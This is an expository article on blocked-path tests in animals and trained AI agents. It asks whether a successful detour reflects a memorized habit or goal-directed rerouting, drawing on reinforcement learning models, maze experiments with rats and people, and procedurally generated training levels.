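# Memorized detours and goal-directed rerouting in trained AI agents

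## The blocked-path test and its rival explanation

A blocked-path test obstructs an agent's usual means to an end to see whether the agent reaches the same end by other means. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a frog in a tank, a program that steers through a maze, or a language model that edits code. Psychologists have run such tests on animals for over a century, and AI researchers now use them to find out whether a trained system pursues a goal. If an agent keeps arriving at the same place however the route changes, the destination seems to explain its behaviour better than the route does. But a trained system may have already encountered both the obstacle and the way round it in training, and may be repeating what it learned.

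The idea behind the blocked-path test predates the experiments. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. When a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it forever and never go round the edge, whereas Romeo soon climbs a wall built between him and Juliet or finds another way. Similarly, air bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an inverted jar, but a frog explores until it has swum down and out under the rim. James concluded that the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means to them, is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". A blocked path is the simplest way to test for a fixed end and varying means, because on an open path the filings and Romeo both go straight to their targets.

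James also knew that useful behaviour can come from blind mechanism, as digestion and plant growth do. A headless frog was harder to classify. If acid is put on its right knee, the right foot wipes it off, and if that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mechanism would have kept moving the right stump, so the frog must be acting for a purpose. James reported the argument and left open whether it was sound. The spinal cord could just as well hold a second response for when the first one fails, and roughly the same doubt now applies to trained AI agents.

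### A closed door in a maze

Suppose a program moves through a grid maze, one square at a time, towards a goal square. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and in current systems the policy is usually a trained neural network. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning. They run the agent through many attempts, called episodes, and adjust the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Suppose the trained agent normally takes a short route through a door, and an experimenter closes the door. This kind of deliberate change to the agent's situation is called a perturbation. The agent walks up to the door, turns round, follows a longer corridor and reaches the goal.

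Project Telos, a research effort to detect and measure goals in AI systems, proposes tests of this kind, in which the experimenter inserts a wall, moves the goal square, or teleports the agent in the middle of a run. Its researchers would count consistent adaptation as evidence for a goal and failure as evidence against one. They want successive levels of testing to rule out other explanations, including memorisation. A wall can rule out memorisation only if the agent has not encountered it before.

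There are two explanations of the agent's success at the closed door. It may have followed a memorized detour, which is an alternative learned in training for that kind of obstacle and taken without working out whether it reaches the goal now. The door may have been closed in thousands of training episodes, and the network may have learned to turn left whenever it is closed, which a stored policy can do without planning. Or the agent may have shown goal-directed rerouting, which is choosing an alternative because it leads to the goal in the current situation. If the experimenter had also bricked up the far end of the corridor in full view of the agent, an agent following a memorized detour would still have walked into the dead end, while one rerouting towards the goal would have tried something else. With the corridor open, both agents take the same steps, so a recording of the run would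 not distinguish them.

Animals form habits of this kind too. In *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017) describe an early experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose chickens used a detour for some 75 to 80 trials and then tended to ignore a shortcut when he offered one. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, a toolkit that changes the rules of a maze after an agent has learned it, expect something similar of artificial agents. If a door that always needed a key is now unlocked, an agent that does not explore may keep fetching the key.

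The two explanations do not cover every case. An animal that gives up on a barrier and wanders off may happen to see the food from the far end. Kabadayi and colleagues also report that robots matched chicks on one detour task without a built-in map or any other internal representation of where the goal was. By exploring and reacting to what their sensors detected, 22 out of 24 chose a correct compartment. Still, luck and wandering tend to produce hesitation and uneven results over repeated trials, while a well-learned detour is quick and reliable and therefore harder to distinguish from goal-directed rerouting.

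### Identical play, different players

A comparison in Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* shows that the overlap can be complete. Two programs play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, which looks ahead through the possible continuations, assumes the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, since each of the nine squares is either empty or holds one of two marks. If the table lists the moves that minimax would choose, the two programs play identically.

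If the winning rule is reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player, given the new rule, still plays optimally. The table still gives the moves that used to win, and will lose to "any opponent with half a brain", in Shah's words. Shah concludes that saying an agent pursues a goal means predicting what it will do in novel circumstances. On this view, more games under the old rule would not help distinguish the two players.

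If two policies give each action the same probability in every situation in some set, no test within that set can distinguish them, however often it is repeated. The post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* observes that a maze-solver may run a search or rely on good rules of thumb. A commenter replied that two such solvers would not behave alike everywhere. They need only behave alike in the environments used for training and testing, which are the only ones where anyone has observed them.

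The lookup table in Shah's example fails because nobody put the reversed game into it. With a second set of at most 19,683 rows and a note of which rule applies, a table would handle the reversal as well as minimax does, and an observer might well conclude that it wants to win. A rule change therefore distinguishes the table from minimax only if the table's makers did not provide for it.

The minimax player succeeds only because it receives the new rule. Agents in blocked-path tests are not always told what has changed. In one NovGrid maze, a yellow key opens the door during training, but afterwards only a blue key does, and nothing on the grid shows the difference. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that the agent must experience such a change to be aware of it. Even a perfect planner would carry the yellow key to the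 door at first, so an agent's first failure is not evidence that it lacks a goal.

One reader of Shah's post objected that a goal did go into the making of the table, since somebody chose those moves in order to win. That is true, and it is true of trained policies as well: reward for reaching the goal square shaped the maze agent's detour. But the goal that picked out the behaviour may belong to the developer or the training process without being anywhere in the agent. (Nor do learning and goal pursuit exclude each other; an agent can learn to pursue a goal.)

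### How closely a test can match training

What a success shows therefore depends on training coverage, which is the range of situations, obstacles and alternatives in the agent's training. A test can match that coverage at three levels.

- **The same instance.** Training contained this very maze, with this door closed and this corridor open. Recall is enough to pass.
- **The same pattern.** The maze is new, but training contained others in which a closed door stood on the short route and an open corridor led round it. A habit of turning back at closed doors and taking the next opening will often work.
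- **Only the same general rule.** Training never paired this kind of obstacle with this kind of solution. What carries over is the rule that the agent should reach the goal with the actions available to it.

To illustrate the last case, suppose the training mazes contained loose balls, which the agent learned to carry to a marked square, but no ball ever blocked the only corridor. In the test, a ball does block it. The agent knows how to pick up balls because it has done so thousands of times, but it has never done so to clear a path.

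A test case has instance novelty if that exact case was not in training, though others of the same pattern may have been. It has structural novelty if the pattern of obstacle and solution was absent from training. An unfamiliar maze with a familiar closed door has only instance novelty, so success there rules out recall of that maze but not a habit learned on similar mazes. The ball in the corridor has structural novelty, and a memorized detour is a much less plausible explanation there because it is hard to say what the agent could have memorized.

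The borders between levels are not sharp. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates test settings inside the training range from settings outside it, and describes a case in between, where each factor takes a value familiar from training but the combination is new. For example, a simulator might vary friction and gravity one at a time in training and both at once in the test. Whether this counts as a new pattern probably depends on whether the two changes interact. In a maze with two closed doors in succession, the agent may only need to apply one old habit twice, whereas two doors that cannot both be open at once might require something new.

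François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes a related scale. Local generalization is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution after dense sampling of examples, such as a new instance of an old pattern. Broad generalization extends to situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet also distinguishes what is new to a system from what is new to its developer. This distinction matters when designing obstacles, because a developer who thinks of the closed door beforehand can supply the answer by writing a rule for it or adding closed doors to the training mazes.

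### Why training makes the rival explanation heavier

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who tested chimpanzees, dogs and chickens at wire fences, gave the most weight to detours made on the first trial. In animals, this helps rule out practice as the explanation. Chicks have managed detours within a few days of hatching, when they have had little time to practise, and an experimenter who raised them knows most of what they have encountered. But a trained agent has often had many trials in training before its first trial in the test.

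Even small experiments give agents a great deal of practice. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) used 8-by-8 mazes and introduced its changes at episode 50,000, well after all the agents had settled into a stable policy. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* refers to millions of games for an agent that learns chess from examples of play, without searching through moves. Large language models train on much of the public internet, where people have explained how to get past a very large number of obstacles. Training also weakens detours that fail, because they earn no reward, so the habits that remain mostly reach the goal and therefore look purposeful.

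Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how this might look in practice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids that it could see in full. In one design, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now served no purpose, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another design, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

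Arghal and colleagues conjecture that associations from training influence the model, such as the link between keys and progress in many games. If so, the perfect score at the locked door is less impressive than it looks, because a habit of going for keys would have helped to produce it. But a fixed response to keys cannot fully explain the results, because the model left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door. The experiment gives reason to suspect a mixture of habit and goal-directed rerouting, but it cannot show how much each contributes, because the researchers did not examine the training data.

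Outsiders can rarely examine such data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on how much they disclose, with a mean of 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than the year before. Training data was a weak area, as in earlier years. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), finds that companies are most opaque about their training data and the computing power they train with. Companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can still be opaque. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights but score in the bottom half.

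Both explanations are hard to test when the agent's training cannot be inspected. An experimenter may mistake a well-practised detour for a new one, and a sceptic can attribute any success to something similar in the training data. The sceptic's explanation is weak until someone specifies what the agent would have had to learn and looks for it.

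## How a stored policy produces a detour without planning

In a small maze, we can list everything an agent would have to learn for a memorized detour. Suppose the agent is at a junction where the left corridor leads to the goal square in three steps and the right corridor in five, and entering the goal earns a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards by multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, one on the third step is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and one on the fifth is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. An agent that has stored 0.81 for "left" and 0.656 for "right", and always picks the larger number, will go left. It doesn't need a map, and the two numbers don't record where the corridors lead.

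A standard method called Q-learning fills in such a table from experience. After every move it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the situation the agent ended up in. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor is γ, and the learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the stored value. Over many attempts, the step into the goal acquires a value of 1, the step before it 0.9, and the left turn at the junction 0.81. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) describe such values in *Predictive representations* as cached answers to questions about the future. An agent can look them up with very little computation, but it can only answer questions whose answers it has stored.

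### A blocked corridor, with and without practice

Now suppose an experimenter blocks the left exit of the junction, the agent can see the block, and training included mazes with a block in this place. "Junction with left open" and "junction with left blocked" are then two situations, each with its own row in the table. In the blocked row, a step to the left leaves the agent in place and delays its right turn by one step, so training has set "left" to 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590 and "right" to 0.656. With only these two additional stored numbers, the agent turns right on the very first test trial without touching the block.

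Suppose instead that no training maze had a block and that the agent cannot see this one. Its table has a single row for the junction, where the value of "left" is still 0.81. If the table no longer changes, the agent pushes against the block forever, as James's iron filings press against the card. If the agent is still learning, each failed step brings no reward and leaves it at the same junction, so the update multiplies the value of "left" by 1 − 0.1α. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the value falls from 0.81 through 0.770, 0.731, 0.694 and 0.660 to 0.627. The fifth failure brings it below 0.656, the value of "right", and the agent turns right. With a learning rate of 0.1, the switch takes 21 failures.

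*Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* (2018) states that a pure learner of this kind would fail detour tasks because it cannot adapt quickly when the connections between places change. This is true of the agent without practice, but the agent with practice passes at once because it already adapted during training. Developers often aim for this. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) describes extensive simulation and pretraining as common workarounds for slow adaptation, meant to cover every possibility in advance.

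An agent's response to a visible block that never appeared in training is harder to predict. A policy stored as a table has no row for that situation, but a neural network produces some output for any input, and its output here depends on which training situations the new one resembles. The network may treat the block like the ordinary walls it has learned to turn away from, or it may ignore the block and go left.

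### Cached values, successor representations and search

An agent can store things other than a table of action values. Two other kinds of learner matter for blocked-path tests, and the differences between them are easiest to see when the obstacle is some distance away. In the next example, the left exit is open again, but there is a closed door at the far end of the left corridor, just before the goal and out of sight of the junction.

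An agent with cached action values walks down the corridor and pushes at the door until the value of going forward drops below that of stepping back. It then retreats one square. The value of going forward from that square is still 0.9, so the agent goes back to the door. The drop in value spreads back to the junction only through repeated visits, one square at a time. Carvalho and colleagues make the general point that blocking a route changes a model of the maze in one place but changes cached values over a wide area, since each value depends on everything that comes after it.

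The second learner uses a successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each square in future, and keeps the rewards in a separate list:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹, and V = MR

P holds the probability of moving from each square to each other square in one step under the agent's usual behaviour, and I is the identity matrix. An entry M(s, s′) adds up the expected visits to s′ after starting in s, counting a visit n steps away as γⁿ. R lists the reward in each square, and multiplying the two gives V, the value of each square. If the agent always follows a corridor to its end, the entry linking the first square on the left to the goal is 0.9² = 0.81, and the entry for the first square on the right is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The agent moves to the neighbouring square with the higher value, so in the undisturbed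 maze it goes left, like the agent with the table. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later, which puts an extra factor P into the formula for M.)

The third learner stores a model: which square each move leads to, and what reward that square holds. When it has to choose, it works out the consequences:

Q(s, a) = R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is now the square that the model gives for the move. The formula resembles the Q-learning update, but the calculation takes place at the moment of choice and follows the model through as many steps as it takes to reach the goal. Once the model contains the closed door, the best that can follow a left turn is to walk back and take the right corridor, which reaches the goal on the seventh step and is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531. The right turn is worth 0.656, so the agent goes right. If it discovers the door by walking into it, it goes straight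 back past the junction without the dithering of the first learner.

A model helps only while it is accurate. Madani and colleagues tested agents that looked for food on a grid where some barriers moved from day to day and the agents were always somewhat unsure of their position. Agents that remembered what they had encountered, built maps and used them to plan could need less than a twentieth of the steps that simpler agents took. They kept this advantage only if the barriers changed slowly enough and their position estimates were good enough, and they had to update the map and replan whenever an unexpected barrier stopped them.

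### Why moving a wall reveals more than moving a reward

Experimenters can change either the rewards in a maze or its transitions (which places lead to which). For a fair comparison of the learners, the agent should discover the change locally, without walking to it from the junction. The experimenter therefore places the agent in the second square of the left corridor, where it finds either that the square now carries a penalty of 0.5 or that the door ahead is closed. The agent then has to choose a route when it is back at the junction.

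| Learner | Penalty in the left corridor | Closed door at the end of the left corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Cached action values | Left 0.81, right 0.656: goes left | Left 0.81, right 0.656: goes left |
| Successor representation | Left 0.36, right 0.656: goes right | Left 0.81, right 0.656: goes left |
| Search over a model | Left 0.531, right 0.656: goes right | Left 0.531, right 0.656: goes right |

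The agent with a successor representation handles the penalty well because it only has to change one number in R. Multiplying again gives −0.5 × 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.36 for the left, and the agent avoids the corridor without any search. The closed door is harder to handle because the agent consults the entry for the first square at the junction, and that entry still contains the old expectation of reaching the goal, even though the agent has learned that the second square no longer leads there. It has to walk the corridor again before the entry changes.

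Changing the reward therefore separates cached action values from the other two learners but cannot distinguish a successor representation from a search. Closing the door does distinguish these two, as a blocked-path test must. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, built on this property of the successor representation to show how apparently planned choices could come from much simpler learning.

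Psychologists have tested people on both kinds of change. In the experiment that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes, participants first saw two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second image onwards, with either the rewards or the third images swapped, and chose between the two starting images. Nobody had seen the changed sequences from the beginning, so a correct choice required combining the old first step with the new ending. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) reports that people, too, have difficulty when the transitions change, and that the researchers who found this called it a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

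### Relearning during the test

An agent may also get around an obstacle because it learns to do so during the test. The agent without practice, which bumped into the blocked left exit five times, ends its first trial with "left" at 0.627. On the second trial it turns right immediately. It reaches the goal in all ten trials, nine of them without error, although training contained no blocked maze and the agent never planned. Someone who saw only the later runs might mistake them for a memorized detour or for rerouting.

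Animal research has the same problem. Kabadayi and colleagues note that most detour studies test the same animals repeatedly, that the animals improved over trials in several of these studies, and that they also became faster in many. An average over all the trials therefore mixes what the animal could do at the start with what it learned during the test. The first trial, to which Köhler gave the most weight, is least affected. With artificial agents, experimenters can rule out this kind of relearning entirely by stopping the table or the network's weights from changing during the test.

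### Tolman and Honzik's maze

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment in which a practised detour and an inference from the layout led to different choices. Three paths of increasing length ran from the start of a maze to a food box. Paths 1 and 2 shared a stretch. A block at point A closed only path 1, but a block at point B, on the shared stretch, closed both.

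Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) describe the procedure in detail in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, where they repeat it with simulated rats. On the first day, the animals explore the maze and come to prefer path 1, the shortest. For the next 13 days, ten of the twelve daily runs have a block at A. The animal has to walk up to the block and return to the first junction before it can choose between paths 2 and 3, and it learns to take path 2. The other two runs have no block, to maintain the preference for path 1. On day 15, the block moves to B for seven runs.

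By then an animal has made 130 runs with path 1 blocked, which is ample practice for memorizing a detour back to path 2. When the block is at point B, this habit takes the animal to the wrong side of it. An animal that combines the position of the block with its knowledge of the layout should skip path 2 and take path 3, the longest path and the one it has had least reason to use. Tolman and Honzik's rats tended to take path 3. A successor representation would not have helped them on the first such run, because it would still predict that path 2 leads to the food.

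The design works because the obstacle blocks both the usual route and the known alternative. But a rat can relearn during the seven runs, since after trying path 2 once and finding it closed, it can take path 3 from then on. An average over all seven runs is therefore weaker evidence of inference than the first choice alone.

Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats also show how a planner can fail. They planned by spreading a signal backwards from the goal through a learned map, and a block in the maze stopped the signal. In a maze of the original size, the 40 animals chose path 3 significantly more often than path 2. In a maze four times as large, animals without the model's coarser map no longer preferred either path. They still planned in the same way, but the signal faded with distance until it was lost in noise, and beyond that point they chose at random. A failed detour may therefore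 mean that the goal was too far away for the planner.

In Tolman's later Sunburst maze, from 1946, rats learned a winding route to food and then found it blocked, with 18 new paths fanning out from a central platform. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led most directly towards the food. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found more shortcutting than chance would produce in only 17% of the experiments. Animals more often favoured paths next to the old route. These findings do not refute Tolman's 1930 result, because the rats in that experiment knew all three paths, whereas the Sunburst shortcut was a path the rats had never walked. They are still a reason not to rely heavily on a single classic experiment.

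### Rats and people in the Tartarus maze

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, compared the three kinds of learner directly with living navigators. Their Tartarus maze was a square of 10 by 10 removable sections with a hidden goal. Nine rats ran on a real version for chocolate milk. Eighteen people moved through a virtual version for money, with fog on the floor so that they could see only the sections next to them. Both groups first learned to find the goal with every section in place. The researchers then took sections out to block the direct way, and put everyone through the same 25 layouts, with ten trials on each, a new starting point every time and a limit of 45 seconds.

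The researchers led each artificial agent along the path that the person or rat had taken, and at every step they used the agent's stored or calculated values to compute the probability of the next move. This showed which agent best matched each run. The agent with the successor representation best explained 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the agent with cached action values explained the behavior worst overall. When the agents chose their own moves, those with cached values tended to stay in the same area if a barrier cut off their learned route. They got worse over the ten trials because the later starting points required longer and more roundabout paths. The agents with a successor representation made similar mistakes at first but learned to avoid dead ends within a few trials.

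The people's individual moves supported the successor representation, but their success rate was closest to that of the agent that searched over a model, which reached the goal most often. Someone comparing only success rates would have wrongly concluded that people plan. Blocked-path tests that record only whether an AI agent arrived can lead to the same mistake.

Rats and people can therefore make detours through a rearranged maze, sometimes close to the best possible path, while behaving most like an agent that never searches. This weakens detours as evidence of planning, but it does not show that planning was absent. The successor representation was the best match among three candidate agents, and it handled the barriers partly by relearning, since all three agents kept learning through the ten trials. The agents also carried over what they had learned on earlier layouts, and a layout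 was easier for them when its best moves were similar to those in the previous one. On a new layout, human paths were closer to those of the searching agent during the first five trials and closer to those of the successor representation during the last five. People may well have planned while a layout was new and relied on stored expectations once they knew it.

### A block that comes and goes

Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017) found stronger signs of planning in people in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*. Participants moved a marker across a grid of 4 by 7 squares that contained hidden obstacles. Some squares imposed losses, most of them only intermittently, so the shortest path was often not the best. Participants practiced for six blocks with random starts and goals, then completed one block that checked what they had learned. In the test that followed, the best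 path was closed in a third of the trials. In the first experiment, 17 of 19 participants switched to the best remaining path. In the second, 27 of 36 did, and seven others took the next best.

The researchers fitted 12 models to each person's choices during practice, then used the same settings to predict that person's choices in the test. During practice, when nothing was blocked, a hybrid of successor representation and search described choices best in the second and third experiments, but it gave nearly all the weight to the successor representation. This hybrid predicted choices poorly once the path was closed. Search over a model then did best in the second and third experiments, with probabilities of 0.57 and 1 of being the leading model among those compared. In the first experiment, which had fewer paths and fewer uncertain losses, a version of the successor representation that simply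 looked for the shortest path did best, with a probability of 0.68. The evidence for planning is therefore strong in the third experiment, modest in the second and absent in the first.

The predictions differed most at the closed path. In the first experiment, the successor model still gave a probability of 0.63 to the move that was no longer possible and only 0.08 to turning back. The searching model gave the impossible move 0.03. The predictions had differed little on unblocked trials, because the stored expectations were still correct there.

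Differences in experimental design help reconcile the results from the two mazes. In the Tartarus maze, each layout stayed in place for ten trials, long enough for stored expectations to adjust. In Fakhari and colleagues' grid, the block appeared at random and was usually gone on the next trial, and the models had to predict behaviour in blocked trials without having been fitted to any. De Cothi and colleagues predict that people will look more like planners when the surroundings change rapidly. Fakhari and colleagues suggest that a surprise could switch a person from stored expectations to search, but they did not test such a model. Their participants were also less surprised than a rat would be, because the instructions had warned them that an accident might close a road and force them to find a detour.

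## What training on procedurally generated levels covers

The agent that turned right on its first trial at the blocked junction could do so because its training mazes had contained the same block. Whether a real agent has had such practice often depends on chance, because many developers use procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes each environment, or level, from a random number called a seed. Anyone with the generator can estimate how likely training was to include a particular obstacle.

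### From seed to policy update

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) describes a level generator for a simple version of the video game Zelda, where the player has to grab a key and leave through a door while avoiding enemies. The generator lays out a maze and removes some of its walls at random. It then puts the player on a random empty tile, places the key and the door far from the player, and adds enemies at a distance. If one seed determines all the random choices, that seed always gives the same level.

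The agent then plays the level. The training program records its trajectory (the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt) and its rewards, and uses them to update the network. The next episode starts on another level. The network never receives the seed or the generator's rules. If the levels keep changing, it has to learn responses that earn rewards on many of them, such as following a wall to the next gap, rather than responses that help in only one maze, such as turning left at the third junction.

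*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this kind of generator, where one seed determines many features of a level, with environments that give direct control over each factor. With such a generator, an experimenter who wants the same maze with one door closed has to edit the level itself, because a new seed also changes the walls, the key and the enemies.

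Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators for four games can produce between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels, depending on the difficulty, so a new seed will almost always give a level the agent has never played. But in Zelda, one of the four games, every generated level is a maze with a key, a door and some enemies, so a very large number of levels may contain only a small number of patterns.

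### The chance that training contained an obstacle

Suppose a share p of a generator's levels contains a certain obstruction, such as a closed door on the shortest route. The probability that none of n independently generated training levels contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the obstruction appears in 2% of levels, this probability is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, for 100 training levels. For 500 levels, it is about 0.004%, and on average ten of the levels contain the obstruction.

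| Share of levels with the obstruction | Absent from 100 levels | Absent from 500 levels | Absent from 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.04% | 96% | 82% | 1.8% |

The last row applies to a combination of obstructions. If two obstructions occur independently, each in 2% of levels, they occur together in 0.04% of levels. After 500 levels, training has almost certainly included each obstruction, but there is still an 82% chance that it has never included both in the same level.

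The right value of p is the share of levels in which the object gets in the agent's way. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) added a key and a locked door to randomly generated mazes. In most of these mazes, the agent could reach the goal without the key, and the door served only as a piece of wall. The door blocked the only route in a very small subset, so counting the training mazes that contained a door would have greatly overstated the agents' practice at unlocking one. Agents trained on uniformly sampled mazes solved 52% of hand-designed mazes in which they had to unlock the door, compared with 76% for agents trained and tested on mazes without doors.

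The formula also leaves out repetition, and an agent usually plays each training level many times. In CoinRun, a platform game discussed below, an episode ends after at most 1,000 steps, so a typical training run of 200 million steps contains at least 200,000 episodes. If these are spread evenly over 500 levels, the agent plays each level at least 400 times. An obstruction in ten levels would then be present in at least 4,000 attempts, though the agent may not reach it in all of them.

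### How many levels it takes

An agent can train on levels that contain an obstacle without learning a general way round it. The standard early evidence comes from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the training set. In almost all the games, agents with small training sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels, presumably because what the agent learned on one level helped it on others.

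Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for testing generalization, roughly the number at which it begins to appear. An obstruction that occurs in 2% of levels is very likely to appear in a set that size, in about ten levels on average. But an agent can evidently learn a separate response for each of those ten levels, tied to how the level looks. With 10,000 levels, about 200 contain the obstruction, and a single habit that works on all of them becomes easier to learn than 200 separate responses.

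In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues presented the levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on the first level, the agent moved on when it completed a level, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, the agents lost this competence, which showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. To someone who watched only the training runs, the agents would have seemed to be dodging enemies and getting round obstacles on purpose.

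Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, repeated the comparison in Super Mario Bros. They trained three kinds of agent, all rewarded for progress and for finishing the level. The "runner" had no other reward, the "killer" earned extra for defeating enemies, and the "collector" earned extra for coins and power-ups. They tested the agents on 1,000 levels kept out of training.

| Training levels | Runner wins | Killer wins | Collector wins |
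|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

These percentages come from a lenient scoring rule. A level counted as won if the agent reached the end in any of ten attempts, so the runner's 64.8% is compatible with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 6.5% to 64.8%. This is a serious weakness for a blocked-path test, because an agent that behaves partly at random gets ten chances to find the way round by luck.

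The killer got worse when its training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 levels. Arimura and colleagues suggest this may be because the length of training was fixed, so with five times as many levels, the agent played each one about a fifth as often. They add that fighting enemies is risky and may take more practice than running past them. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, training on more levels can mean less practice on each, and an agent that fails on a new level may simply not have finished learning.

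### What a held-out seed rules out

An agent that succeeds on a held-out seed cannot be recalling that level, but the level came from the same generator as the training levels, so its patterns of obstacle and solution were probably all in training. Justesen and colleagues warn that an agent can overfit "on a higher level", to the distribution of levels that the generator produces. Tests on fresh seeds cannot detect this kind of overfitting, however many seeds the experimenter uses.

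Their own agents' results show how much performance on human-designed levels can depend on the generator. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, an agent trained on gradually harder levels won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five human-designed levels. In Solarfox, a game of collecting gems, an agent reached 63% of the maximum score on the hardest generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones, although this result comes from a single training run.

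In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically with policies that steer a wheeled robot using a laser scanner. They used four map generators. One scatters obstacles over open ground, one builds mazes with right-angled corridors, one makes passages that meet at irregular angles, and one assembles tiles into layouts such as warehouses and caverns. They trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all four, then tested every policy on 1,000 maps from each generator. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over three training runs.

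| Trained on | Open ground | Mazes | Irregular passages | Tiled layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Irregular passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| Tiled layouts | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

In mazes, the open-ground policy drove straight towards the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of runs, although it appears to reroute very well on maps from its own generator. A maze often requires the robot to drive away from the goal for a while. On open ground, it can pass scattered obstacles with a small swerve and keep heading roughly for the goal, so testing it on many more open-ground maps would not have exposed the failure.

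Maps from a new generator can still share patterns with the training maps. The policy trained on tiled layouts succeeded on 93.5% of maps with irregular passages, which it had never trained on, probably because the tiled layouts already included narrow corridors and open areas. The policy trained on all four kinds of map averaged 91.5% across them, but that figure does not measure how it would handle a fifth kind.

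Even this broadly trained policy had trouble with long detours. It ran out of time in 19.1% of mazes, and Jestel and colleagues conclude that it had learned to avoid collisions but could not commit to a long detour when the direct path was blocked. On a real robot in a maze-like arena, it drove into a dead end, came out, and drove back in. A policy with a memory entered that dead end once, briefly explored another, and then reached the goal. In a separate comparison, giving the policy directions along a path computed by A*, a standard search algorithm, raised its success in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%. The rerouting there came from a planner outside the network, so a test of the whole system would detect planning that the trained policy did not do.

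Mead and colleagues' experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto storage squares, show that coverage can also fail because most generated levels are unsolvable. The random generator placed 15 walls and up to ten boxes on a 9-by-9 grid, and a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. Agents trained on uniformly sampled levels solved none of 20 hand-made puzzles. Agents trained with the best method, which replayed and modified levels where the agent's score seemed far below the best possible, solved 51%. Four of the puzzles were not solved by any method.

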